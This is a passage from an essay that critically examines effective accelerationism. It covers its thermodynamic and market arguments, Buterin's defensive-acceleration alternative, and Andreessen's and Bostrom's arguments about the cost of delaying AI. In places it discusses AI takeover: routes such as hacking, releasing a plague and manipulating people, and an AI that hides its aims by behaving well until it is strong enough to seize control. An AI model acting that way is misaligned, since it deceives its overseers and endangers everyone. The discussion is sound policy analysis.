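Accessibility also depends on rates, which thermodynamics does not fix. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, graphite has a lower free energy than diamond, so thermodynamics favors the change from diamond to graphite. But a diamond doesn't turn into graphite on a human timescale, because its carbon atoms would first have to cross a high energy barrier. Finding the height of such a barrier requires studying the chemistry.

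*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a long LessWrong post about e/acc's use of England, makes this its main complaint. The post finds no mistake in England's derivation, but no clear way to use it to predict whether a planet will develop life, let alone capitalism. Mercury, for example, absorbs and emits about as much solar energy as the Earth, because it is smaller but closer to the Sun, yet it has no life. A scientist would have to work out a planet's full chemistry to fill in the equation's accessibility term, and would then hardly need the equation.

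### From a flask to the universe

England's theory applies to a system with an outside source of energy and surroundings that can absorb its heat. The Earth is such a system, since it receives sunlight and radiates heat into space. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that the universe as a whole is not, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside is driving it. Verdon and bayeslord make a claim about which futures the universe favours, so they are applying the theory outside the conditions under which England derived it.

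If the universe did favour entropy, making black holes would serve that end better than spreading life or building data centres. Black holes contain vastly more entropy than all the stars, gas and planets together. In the comments to *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, its author imagines a civilisation that uses the entire energy output of the Milky Way and one day steers two small black holes apart to protect an inhabited system. Preventing the merger would avert more entropy than the civilisation could produce in 3 trillion years. That figure looks too high. A galactic output of 10^37 watts gives nearer 200 billion years, which is still more than ten times the present age of the universe.

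The *Notes* also change a key term partway through the argument. In the early steps, matter captures free energy and converts it "to more entropy". Later, when Verdon and bayeslord discuss the will of the universe, civilisations convert free energy "to utility". Entropy and utility are different, since a barrel of oil produces much the same entropy whether it burns at a leaking well or in ambulance engines, but is far more useful in the engines.

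The argument has the same gap when it moves from bacteria to economies. England's equations concern particles with definite energies, and nobody has derived a similar result for firms or markets. Nor does using more energy imply greater intelligence. An aluminium smelter uses far more electricity than a university, but few people would call it the more intelligent organisation. The idea that life, minds and markets are one process on different scales may be a fruitful analogy, but Crooks's theorem does not establish it.

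### What England says about his theory

Jeremy England's early publicity gave e/acc some encouragement. Quanta Magazine's *A New Physics Theory of Life* (2014) said that England, then 31, thought he had found the physics behind life's origin and evolution. He told the magazine that life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill" and that making copies of yourself is a great way to dissipate more energy.

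England was more guarded in print, and he became more guarded in public too. In a 2015 article, which a reader quotes under *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, he wrote that dissipation need not keep rising, and that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet". By 2017 he had tested his ideas in simulations. In one, he and Jordan Horowitz simulated a soup of 25 chemicals in which outside energy boosted some of the reactions. The soup often settled into ordinary equilibrium. But it reached rare states of very high energy use about four times as often as chance would predict, according to Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life*.

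England told the magazine he was not claiming to have shown where life as we know it came from. Other scientists were divided about how much his work explained. The physicist Sara Walker thought his account was necessary but not sufficient, since Jupiter's Great Red Spot has also dissipated energy for centuries without becoming alive. Eugene Shakhnovich, who had supervised England as an undergraduate, called any link to biology "pure and shameless speculations".

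The plainest statement came in 2020, in *Jeremy England on Biology, Thermodynamics, and the Bible*, an episode of the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape. Carroll asked what rule requires a system to absorb energy as fast as possible, and England replied that "there is no such rule". Some systems organise themselves to take in more energy from their surroundings. In others that he and his colleagues had studied, the particles jumped about at first and then settled into arrangements that absorbed less. England thinks the second kind resembles the way a living body keeps itself stable, because most ways of adding energy to an organism, such as dynamite or gamma rays, wreck it. Whether a system comes to absorb more or less energy depends on its materials and the pattern of the incoming energy.

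The *Notes* cite a physicist to support the claim that there is a universal bias towards capturing energy. Two years before Verdon and bayeslord wrote the *Notes*, that physicist had denied that any such bias exists.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the universe does tend towards bigger and more energy-hungry civilisations, it does not follow that anyone ought to help. The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals often move from statements about what *is* the case to statements about what *ought* to be, without explaining the step. A reader who commented on the *Notes* put the objection as a story. Your mother has cancer, and her doctor declines to treat it because it is the will of the universe that she should die and return her nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. The doctor's facts about the nitrogen cycle may all be correct, but they are no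 reason to let her die.

Some philosophers think that facts can ground values, but they usually start from facts about what living creatures need or want. The rate at which a system produces entropy is not a fact of that kind.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, repeatedly raised the gap between "is" and "ought" when he debated Verdon in early 2024. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* describes the repetition as tiresome and suggests it might have been virtue signalling, but a reader of the post replied that Leahy was simply right.

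Verdon replied to Leahy that e/acc aims to maximise free energy, not entropy. Leahy then asked whether e/acc should want to collapse the "false vacuum", a hypothetical event that would release enormous energy and destroy everything in its path. Verdon's correction helps him with the black holes, since a civilisation that wants energy to use has no reason to throw it away. But it also means that the physics he started from no longer supports him. The term in England's equation that makes some outcomes exponentially more likely is heat given off, which doesn't include energy that a civilisation has stored or put to good use.

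Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) reports with approval that Verdon has also described e/acc as a framework others can "fork", the programmers' word for copying a project and changing it. On that reading, a supporter could drop the thermodynamics and keep the rest. The newsletter's writer nearly does so, agreeing that we should align with the will of the universe but suspecting that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* suggests that Verdon should own or disown each of his positions and get less carried away with physics metaphors. Verdon has not given up the physics, though. His later interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, lists a chapter on e/acc's "Physics Framework".

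In the movement's Twitter Spaces, some supporters answered the is-ought objection by arguing that it is pointless to fight the universe because you will lose. This reply raises a different problem, because if the outcome is certain, there is no need to campaign for it.

A careful accelerationist could answer that the tendency works through people, and that their choices affect how soon the outcome arrives. This answer is coherent, but it makes timing a matter of choice, so the accelerationist has to explain why sooner is better. Regulators are also as much a part of the physical universe as founders are. Even someone who cared only about total energy use might side with the regulators, because a civilisation that advances carefully and lasts for a million years will use far more energy than one that races ahead and destroys itself.

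E/acc needs a premise about value, such as that it is good for intelligent life to flourish and spread. Many of its opponents in effective altruism would accept that premise. The disagreement would then be about whether developing AI faster makes that future more likely, which neither Crooks nor England addresses.

### The Kardashev scale

E/acc supporters often measure progress by how much energy a civilisation uses. The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev suggested the idea in 1964, when he was thinking about which alien civilisations a radio telescope might detect. In the usual modern version, a Type I civilisation commands power on the scale of a planet, Type II on the scale of a star, and Type III on the scale of a galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan later filled in the gaps with a formula:

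K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

P is the power the civilisation uses, in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The logarithm of that number is 13.3, which gives K = 0.73.

The Kardashev scale is logarithmic, and each whole step means ten billion times more power. Humanity's rating is nearly three-quarters of the way to Type I, but Type I corresponds to 10^16 watts, about 500 times what we use now. At 3 per cent growth a year, reaching it would take about 210 years. World energy use has grown at closer to 2 per cent a year since 2000, and at that pace it would take more than 300 years.

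If a Type I civilisation generated 10^16 watts on the ground from nuclear fusion, the waste heat would equal about 8 per cent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet by roughly 5°C. Using sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway would add much less heat. Growth in power use of 3 per cent a year would take a civilisation from Type I to Type II in about 780 years, and to Type III in another 780. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so no civilisation could spread across the galaxy fast enough to keep growing at that rate.

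Power use is a useful measure partly because it is hard to fake, and countries where people use very little energy are nearly always poor. But the formula leaves out what the energy is used for, and greater efficiency can lower the score. If Verdon's low-energy chips succeed, for example, humanity's score will fall slightly unless someone finds another use for the power saved.

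## The argument from markets and variety, and the defensive alternative

The second argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* is about how societies find out what works, and it doesn't depend on the thermodynamics. Verdon and bayeslord think a modern society is too complicated for anyone to steer from the top. In their view, firms, states and other groups compete for resources, and those that find something useful grow at the expense of the rest. Competition works best when the competitors differ widely, because the society then tries more things at once. They think regulation slows the search for better technology by making competitors more alike.

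Opponents of central control often also conclude that many competing AI systems would be safer than a few under tight control. Verdon and bayeslord don't go that far in the *Notes*. They say that when a new technology appears, people should let the free market find uses for it.

### The case against steering

Verdon and bayeslord distrust central control for several reasons. Officials rely on crude models that capture a rule's direct effect and perhaps one knock-on effect. Their information is incomplete, and society is chaotic, so small differences today can become large ones later. The *Notes* argue that even total surveillance on the Chinese model would not help, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to something a person could understand. A hierarchy also depends on the honesty of the people at the top and on reports that lose accuracy at each level.

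Much of this is familiar from economics. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that prices combine scraps of local knowledge that no planning office could collect, and the shortages of the Soviet economy suggest he was right. But officials need to know much less to write a safety rule than to plan an economy, just as builders know to put roofs on houses without forecasting the weather two months ahead. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin gives the example of the ozone layer, which is recovering because governments agreed, in the Montreal Protocol, to phase out the chemicals that damaged it. They did not need a model of the world economy, and they left companies to compete over substitutes.

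Chaos is a problem for accelerationists too, because if society is too unpredictable for regulators to foresee what a rule will do, companies can't foresee what a new kind of mind will do either. Verdon could reply that markets work without foresight because competition eliminates whatever fails. His argument therefore depends on how well competition corrects errors, and he and bayeslord support that part with a theorem from genetics.

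### Fisher's theorem

The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published his "fundamental theorem of natural selection" in 1930. It says that natural selection raises the mean fitness of a population at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness:

dm/dt = V_A

Here m is mean fitness, measured as a growth rate. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so it is larger when individuals differ more. V_A is the part of the variance that comes from adding up the separate effects of genes, the part that parents reliably pass on.

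Suppose half of a population grows at 2 per cent a year and half at 6 per cent, and offspring grow at the same rate as their parents. The mean growth rate is 4 per cent. Each half is 0.02 away from it, so the variance is 0.02², or 0.0004. After one year the mean has risen by about that amount, 0.04 percentage points, to 4.04 per cent, because the faster group now makes up slightly more than half of the population.

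In the *Notes*, Verdon and bayeslord say that average fitness changes at a rate "proportional to the variance in fitness", leaving out the words "additive genetic". The omission matters because offspring don't inherit luck. If the faster half had just had a lucky year, the variance would be the same, but mean growth would not rise. Similarly, competition can spread a good product that helped one company grow, because others can copy it, but it can't spread the luck of a company that grew because interest rates fell at the right moment.

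Fisher also counted only the change that selection causes while everything else stays the same. Trees in a forest compete for light, so selection favours the taller ones. Once all the trees are taller, none of them gets more light than before, and each has to maintain a longer trunk. Under the theorem, a population can keep improving by Fisher's measure and end up no better off.

Verdon and bayeslord conclude that "maintaining variance is key to maintaining adaptability". Selection does need variance, since it can't change a population of identical individuals, but variance isn't valuable in itself. Suppose the slower half of the population shrank by 2 per cent a year instead of growing by 2 per cent. The variance would quadruple to 0.0016, and mean growth would at first rise four times as fast, but it would start from 2 per cent instead of 4. The altered population would take 22 years to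 match the original's growth rate, and it would always remain smaller.

Selection also uses up variance. In the original example, the faster group makes up 88 per cent of the population after 50 years and 98 per cent after a century, when more than nine-tenths of the variance has gone. In nature, mutation supplies new variety. In a market, it has to come from new companies, which the winners may be able to keep out. A regulator can reduce variety by imposing one method on everybody, or protect it by stopping the largest company from buying its rivals.

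### What competition selects for

A company is fit, in this sense, if it grows, just as a flu virus is fit if it spreads, but fitness is not the same as welfare. Companies usually grow by selling people things they want, which is why competition often does good. It does less good when customers are addicted or deceived, or when production harms other people. A factory that saves £10 by burning dirty coal and does £15 of damage to its neighbours' lungs will beat a cleaner rival, although society loses £5 each time.

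London's smog of 1952 came from many people making that kind of choice at once. Air pollution in Britain has since fallen steeply, and Buterin credits deliberate action rather than the "techno-capital machine" that Andreessen celebrates. He explains cheap solar panels the same way, saying that decades of worry about the climate persuaded engineers to work on them and governments and companies to fund the research. Competition between manufacturers also cut the price, so solar power is better evidence for steering a market than for replacing one.

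O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) go much further in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. They belong to the "post-growth" school, whose members think rich countries should stop treating economic growth as the goal, and they accuse e/acc of "blind faith in markets". They argue that competition, profit and speed pull AI developers away from safety, and they want society to manage AI as a commons. They have a good point about incentives wherever a company doesn't pay for the harm its product does. They also argue that developing AGI in an economy devoted to growth would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. This doesn't follow, because an AI learns from its training data and the rewards its developers set, and a company that wants to grow can train a model to give cautious medical advice.

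### When an error is final

Trial and error works only if someone is left to learn from the error. When a restaurant fails, its owners lose money, other owners learn from the mistake, and customers eat somewhere else. A disaster that killed everyone, or permanently ended human control over the future, would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

Suppose that each attempt to build a more powerful AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster. The chance of surviving 50 attempts is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent, and the chance of surviving 100 is about 37 per cent. These odds are the same whether one company makes all the attempts or ten companies divide them equally. If competition leads to more attempts, it increases the danger, even if every company is as careful as before.

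The 1 per cent figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that the risk never falls. If developers learned enough from each attempt to halve the risk of the next, they would have about a 98 per cent chance of surviving any number of attempts. Aviation became safe in roughly this way, as investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed what had caused it.

But aviation had many small disasters to learn from, and none of them could have ended the industry, let alone the species. AI developers could learn in the same way only if small failures came before the large one and resembled it. Buterin writes that one generation of technology often causes a problem and the next fixes it. His examples, smog and ozone loss, fit this pattern because both did their damage slowly enough for governments to respond. Many people who fear AI think a system that wanted control might behave well until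 it was strong enough to take it. If they are right, developers would learn very little from a long run of successful trials.

### Concentrated power and bad regulators

Accelerationists can reply that someone would need great power to stop these trials, and that such power is itself a catastrophic risk. Buterin makes this argument most carefully, though he is not an e/acc purist. Even the worst empires of the past had limits, because rulers could not watch everyone and had to rely on officials and soldiers who might refuse an order. He fears that AI will remove those limits. OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees in 2023, and he thinks similar tools could let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, control a whole country. With machines to watch the population and robots to fight, such a regime might last forever, which would be an existential catastrophe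 even if it killed nobody.

In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, Buterin applied this worry to an AI pause. He argued that an AI just short of the dangerous level would be worth trillions of dollars, so a body able to stop everyone from crossing the line would need nearly the powers of a world government. People would then try to capture that body for other purposes, such as banning genetic enhancement. Buterin suggested imagining that a random major government ended up in charge. Americans who would trust their own government with such power might feel differently if it went to Russia or China.

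Regulators also make mistakes. Buterin thinks the US Food and Drug Administration is far too slow to approve drugs, and he cites delays to Covid tests and vaccines. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) rejects the charge that SB 1047, the bill that California's governor vetoed, threatened open-source AI, but he thinks its drafters fitted it too closely to the technology of the time. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a state-of-the-art model for about $6 million, far below the bill's $100 million threshold. Buterin also expects governments to exempt their own armed forces from any safety rule, although he considers militaries the most likely source of an AI disaster.

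Regulation also risks capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. An AI company has more money and more experts than the officials who oversee it, and a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one. A licensing scheme could therefore leave the world's most powerful technology with a few well-connected firms while doing little to make the public safer.

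These objections are strong against licences and permanent world bodies, but weaker against a rule that every developer must publish its test results, because such a rule gives nobody much power. They also don't show that competition is safe, since a company that beats its rivals can become a monopoly without government help.

In 2023, Buterin ran informal online polls that asked people to imagine that highly advanced AI was too dangerous to release to everyone, and to choose between giving one group a monopoly and delaying the technology by ten years for all. He ran the polls on three platforms, with three possible monopolists, and delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The samples were small and came from people who followed such debates, and the polls did not offer the option of no restriction. But the results suggest that some people who distrust concentrated power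 would accept a long delay to avoid it, a combination that e/acc does not allow for.

### Many AIs or a few

"Polytheistic AI" is the strategy of having many people and companies build AIs so that none becomes far more powerful than the rest. One advantage is that if one AI went wrong, others might detect the problem and help contain it. A flaw in one company's system also need not exist in another's, and no single owner could dictate terms to everyone else.

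Buterin sympathises with this, but he doubts that the balance would last, because many markets turn into monopolies when left alone. He has seen the problem at Ethereum, where the people who run the network try to keep any one program from controlling more than half of it. The share of the most popular program, Prysm, fell from over 70 per cent to under 45 per cent, but only because people worked together to reduce it.

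If AIs come to improve themselves, a small lead could grow unusually quickly. If two AIs both double in ability every year and one is a year ahead, it is always twice as capable as the other. But self-improvement could make each doubling faster than the last. If the leader's ability grows in inverse proportion to the time left before some future date, and its rival follows the same path a year behind, the leader is 1.1 times as capable ten years before that date, twice as capable one year before it and 13 times as capable a month before. Physical limits would eventually end such growth, and a rival could catch up by copying. Still, a small lead today could become decisive later.

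Having many AIs also doesn't guarantee many different kinds of AI. Companies that use similar methods and data may give their systems the same flaws. Even a stable balance among superhuman AIs might leave people with no say in events, a position Buterin compares to that of pets.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin adds that spreading power widely is dangerous when attacking is easier than defending. If any of a thousand groups could use an AI to start a pandemic, the world would have to rely on the restraint of all thousand. Frightened people might then accept a ruler who promised to protect them, and end up with the dictatorship that decentralisation was meant to prevent. On this account, whether many AIs are safer than a few depends heavily on how well people can defend themselves.

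### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin's alternative to e/acc is d/acc, which he spells out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others. Effective altruists had already proposed this under the name "differential technology development", and Buterin acknowledges the debt. He puts more weight than they did on liberal and democratic values, and he wants defences that work without a central authority to decide who is good and who is bad. He divides them into four kinds:

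| Kind of defence | Typical threats | Technologies he favours |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale physical | War, broken supply chains | Local solar power, satellite internet, local food production |
| Biological | Natural and engineered epidemics | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet light, wastewater testing, fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Hacking, theft of data | Secure chips, hardened operating systems, modern cryptography |
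| Information | Scams, misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings |

One of his cryptographic examples is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove a fact without revealing anything else. A voter could prove that she is a citizen without giving her name. Community Notes, a fact-checking system on Twitter, publishes corrections that users from across the political spectrum approve of, so no official has to decide what is true.

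Buterin is warier of weapons, even defensive ones. He argues that enthusiasm for American military technology amounts to a bet that the United States will remain both dominant and good, and e/acc supporters seldom defend that bet.

Buterin's case is easiest to test in biology. An epidemic shrinks once each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. If each patient would normally infect three people, air filters that halve transmission bring the number down to 1.5. Masks and tests that cut the remainder by 40 per cent bring it down to 0.9, which ends the outbreak without a lockdown. Neither defence would be enough alone. In the interview with Wiblin, however, Buterin also imagined an engineered plague in which each patient infects 18 others. The same two measures would only reduce that number to 5.4. Stopping it would take better filters, early detection and a vaccine that arrived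 in time.

Buterin draws on geography for his broader argument that defence can prevail and that freedom benefits when it does. Mountains helped Switzerland keep its independence and its very decentralised government, and the sea did something similar for Britain. On the open steppes of Mongolia, people had to conquer or be conquered. Buterin wants technology to make the world "look more like mountains and rivers". His examples are suggestive but selective. North Korea is mountainous and Japan was an island power in the 1930s, and terrain that keeps invaders out can also protect a tyrant from outside interference.

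A defensive advantage also may not last. The summary of the same interview mentions the Mohists, a school in ancient China that helped cities build better fortifications, which reduced the toll of invasion until attackers developed better siege weapons. Computer security gives some hope, since thieves have had over a decade to steal hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency and most of it is still with its owners. But an attacker needs to find only one weak point that the defender has failed to protect.

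Many of these technologies are also hard to make money from. Clean indoor air protects everyone who enters a building, including people who pay nothing for it, and a company that gives away its vaccine designs can't charge much for them. Some investors are interested, and in 2024 the start-up programme Entrepreneur First offered founders in this field $250,000 of investment. But Buterin doesn't expect ordinary business models to be enough, and he has spent years designing ways for communities to fund projects that benefit everyone. He admits that one of them, quadratic funding, tends to become a popularity contest. If he is right about the shortage of money, that is further evidence that competition alone won't produce the technologies society most needs.

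D/acc has the most difficulty with superintelligent AI. Buterin lists three routes by which an AI might take over (hacking computers, releasing a plague and manipulating people) and proposes a kind of defence against each. This is sensible, but a superintelligence might find a fourth route. For the longer term he hopes that people will merge with their machines. Developers would build AI as a tool instead of an independent agent, and brain-computer interfaces would then link people and AI ever more closely. This plan depends on several technologies that barely exist, and a company that builds independent agents sooner could overtake these efforts.

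### How much slowing Buterin would accept

Buterin starts out reluctant to slow technology down because he thinks delay does enormous harm and rewards whoever cheats. He grants that restraint has worked in some cases, such as limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think it can work forever.

The criticism that most impressed Buterin came from the AI safety community. The world could build its defences first if strong AI were fifty years away, but if AGI might arrive in three years and superintelligence three years after that, speeding up the good technologies would not be enough. Someone would also have to slow the dangerous ones. Buterin admits that his 2023 essay had no real plan for slowing them, and offers two.

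The milder one is legal liability, which would make people pay for the harm their AI does. He would hold users liable first, because they decide what to do with the system and would want AI that follows instructions. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he would add the companies that build or sell AI. He also suggests suing the owners of any equipment that a rogue AI hijacks, which would give every hospital and power company a reason to improve its security. One advantage of liability is that no official has to choose the safest method in advance. But nobody can sue after an extinction, and a company worth $10 billion can lose no more than that, so it has no more reason to avoid a $10 trillion disaster than a $10 billion one.

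If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer hardware, would stop working unless three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, each provided a signature every week. The same signatures would serve every chip, so the bodies could not shut down one country's machines while keeping another's running.

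O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading AI models doubled every five or six months from 2010 to 2024. At that rate, a 90 per cent cut in the world's computing power would undo about a year and a half of growth, and a 99 per cent cut about three years. The comparison is rough because the cut applies to the world's total computing power while the growth rate is for single models, and because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods during the pause.

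The design answers part of Buterin's warning about world government, since it has one function and treats everyone alike. But any one of the three bodies could switch off most of the world's AI by refusing to sign, and a government that gained control of one could use that threat to extract concessions. Buterin calls liability and the hardware pause temporary measures with holes in them. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will run on a laptop in about five years, so a pause would help only if people used the time to build better defences.

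### Verdon and Buterin in 2026

Verdon and Buterin debated the two philosophies on 25 March 2026 in *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), a 98-minute podcast episode from a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of Andreessen's firm. The episode's introduction sums up e/acc as the view that "progress is the only path forward", and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully or risk losing control. The central question of the debate was whether anyone can steer acceleration.

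The setting somewhat favoured Verdon. Eddy Lazzarin, a16z crypto's chief technology officer, led the discussion with the software founder Shaw Walters. The page for a16z's April repeat of the episode, *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), also advertises an interview with Lazzarin called "The Case Against an AI Pause". The conversation began with thermodynamics. According to a16z crypto's chapter times, the two longest parts, on open-source and local AI and on autonomous agents, took about 18 minutes each, and the part on whether to slow AI down took about eight.

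In their writings, Verdon and Buterin both want faster economic and technical progress, and both distrust people who want to run society from the centre. Buterin calls d/acc "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective. But Verdon and bayeslord trust competition to set the direction of technology, while Buterin thinks people have to choose it deliberately. That May, he returned to the theme in *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), where he discussed "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom.

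Their written positions on slowing AI are further apart. Buterin would rather not slow AI, but he wants the means to be ready. The *Notes* oppose top-down control as counter-productive "on sufficiently long timescales", because a society that adapts will eventually outperform one that stands still. This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but a weak one against a pause of one or two years. A better objection, which Buterin himself made in 2024, is that a temporary brake might become permanent in the hands of whoever controlled it.

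## The argument that delay costs lives

Even the pause of a year or two that Buterin would accept in an emergency could lead to many avoidable deaths, because about 60 million people die every year and advanced AI might save many of them. The best-known statement of this argument is by Marc Andreessen, and the most careful is by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people afraid of AI.

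### Andreessen's case

Andreessen made the argument in two essays in 2023. The first, "Why AI Will Save the World", appeared in June on the website of his firm, a16z. He begins by writing that smarter people tend to be healthier, earn more and live longer, and that intelligence gave humanity its science, medicine and energy. He expects AI to give everyone more intelligence to draw on, so he regards developing it as "a moral obligation".

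He says intelligence has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Income per person in the richest countries is probably nearer 100 times that of ancient farmers, but few would dispute that living standards have risen. The comparison between people is weaker evidence, because the fact that a clever person does better than her neighbours is little guide to what happens when a society adds machines cleverer than all of them.

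Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that October, added that only technology can keep an economy growing indefinitely. He argues that the other two sources of growth, more people and more natural resources, are limited because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are finite. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war. He concludes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that allowing deaths that AI would have prevented "is a form of murder". His firm still promotes the essay and in January 2026 reissued a podcast about it, Horowitz and Andreessen (2026), *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

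Andreessen is right that delay can kill people whom nobody counts, but "murder" is the wrong word for failing to save someone. By that standard, an investor who backed a photo-sharing app instead of a cancer laboratory would also be a murderer. His best example of deadly delay is nuclear power, whose decline he blames on the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe. Coal kills hundreds of times as many people as nuclear power per unit of electricity, mostly through air pollution, so caution led to more deaths in countries that burned coal instead. However, the rest of the world could still learn from even the worst reactor accident, at Chernobyl.

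### Baptists and bootleggers

In the June essay Andreessen also tried to explain why so many people disagree with him. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they believed drink was evil, and bootleggers profited from it because it removed their lawful competitors. Andreessen sees the same alliance behind AI regulation. In his account, the Baptists sincerely expect a catastrophe, while the bootleggers want rules that protect their companies from competition or are "paid to be doomers" as professional safety researchers. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. As an example, he points out that the banks considered "too big to fail" are now much bigger, even though Congress passed a law to rein them in after the 2008 financial crisis.

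He is nearly as critical of the Baptists. He suspects that those who build AI and also warn about it are boasting about the importance of their work, and he compares the rest to an apocalyptic cult.

Regulatory capture is a real danger, but if Andreessen distrusts safety researchers because they are paid for their work, the same suspicion applies to him, since his firm invests in AI. He concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments need an answer.

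### The price of a year

Andreessen doesn't say how much safety would justify a delay, but the basic sum is short. The world has about 8.2 billion people. Suppose that AI, once it arrived, could prevent every death. A year's delay would then cost 60 million lives, and extinction would cost 8.2 billion. Counting only people alive today, the delay is worth it if

reduction in the risk of extinction > 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.73 per cent

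A one-year delay that cut the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent would save 82 million lives on average and lose 60 million. A ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 7.3 percentage points to save as many lives as it lost.

The threshold moves when the assumptions change:

| What AI could do | What counts | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent every death | Present lives | 0.73 points |
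| Prevent half of deaths | Present lives | 0.37 points |
| Prevent a tenth of deaths | Present lives | 0.07 points |
| Prevent every death, adding 10 years to each life | Present life-years | 0.18 points |
| Prevent every death | Present lives and the next 1,000 years of births | 0.04 points |

The fourth row accounts for the age of the people who die in a given year, most of whom are old. If AI gave each of them ten more years, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, an ordinary death would lose a quarter as many years of life as a death by extinction. Reversing ageing would remove this difference, because an 80-year-old and a 20-year-old would both have centuries to lose. The threshold would then return to 0.73.

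These are averages, and people's own interests differ. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying in the next year, so for her own survival she should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk by more than 0.07 percentage points. An 85-year-old with a 10 per cent chance of dying should accept the delay only if it cuts the risk by at least about ten points.

### Future generations

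The last row of the table is based on 130 million births a year, roughly the present number. If humanity lasted a million years at that rate, the threshold would fall to about one in two million, and almost any gain in safety would justify waiting a year.

Bostrom took this reasoning to its extreme in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He calculated how many people could live if humanity spread through the surrounding galaxies, and concluded that each second of delay loses the chance of more than 100 trillion lives. This part of his argument resembles e/acc's. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, and if their resources last even one billion, a delay of ten million years loses only 1 per cent of them, while extinction loses them all. Bostrom therefore concluded that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years. He assumed that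 a future life counts as much as a present one, and that it is a loss if a possible person never exists. Many philosophers reject the second assumption.

An accelerationist who accepts both assumptions still has a good reply, because nuclear war or an engineered plague could end humanity during the delay. If superintelligent AI could remove those dangers, and they amount to 0.1 per cent a year, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points, however many future people are at stake. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares these two kinds of danger. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish developers would accept even higher risks. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a related argument in 2020, suggesting that humanity is advanced enough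 to build doomsday technologies but too poor to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth might shorten the dangerous period.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) sets aside future generations and asks what would be best for people alive now. He compares building AI to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die, because everyone now alive will die without some great advance in medicine. He prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which critics of AI often use.

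In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence works, it keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. With a probability x that it kills everyone at once, launching it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

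The 97 per cent figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching, and few people who want a pause would choose never. It also depends on judging a risk to the whole species by its average outcome. Bostrom notes that his probability of doom could equally stand for the expected fraction of people who die. The same calculation would therefore justify killing 96 per cent of humanity for certain to give the survivors 1,400 years each, which hardly anyone would accept.

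Bostrom's second model allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. It implies that the world should wait for as long as

P > (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

P is the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone, m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which safety work reduces P. This refines the sum in the previous section, in which waiting is justified as long as the danger that another year removes outweighs the deaths that the delay causes.

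If the risk falls by 10 per cent of its value each year, r is about 0.105. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent a year, and sets m₁ at 1/1,400. The limit is then 19 per cent, so a world facing a 20 per cent risk should wait eight months. But the real death rate is about 0.73 per cent a year, because most people are young and their remaining years are not spread evenly. With that rate, the limit falls to 6 per cent and the wait grows to nearly 12 years. Today's population will die faster as it ages, so 12 years is somewhat too long, but it is closer than eight months. Using a constant rate of 1/40 therefore accounts for much of the reason the model's wait is so short.

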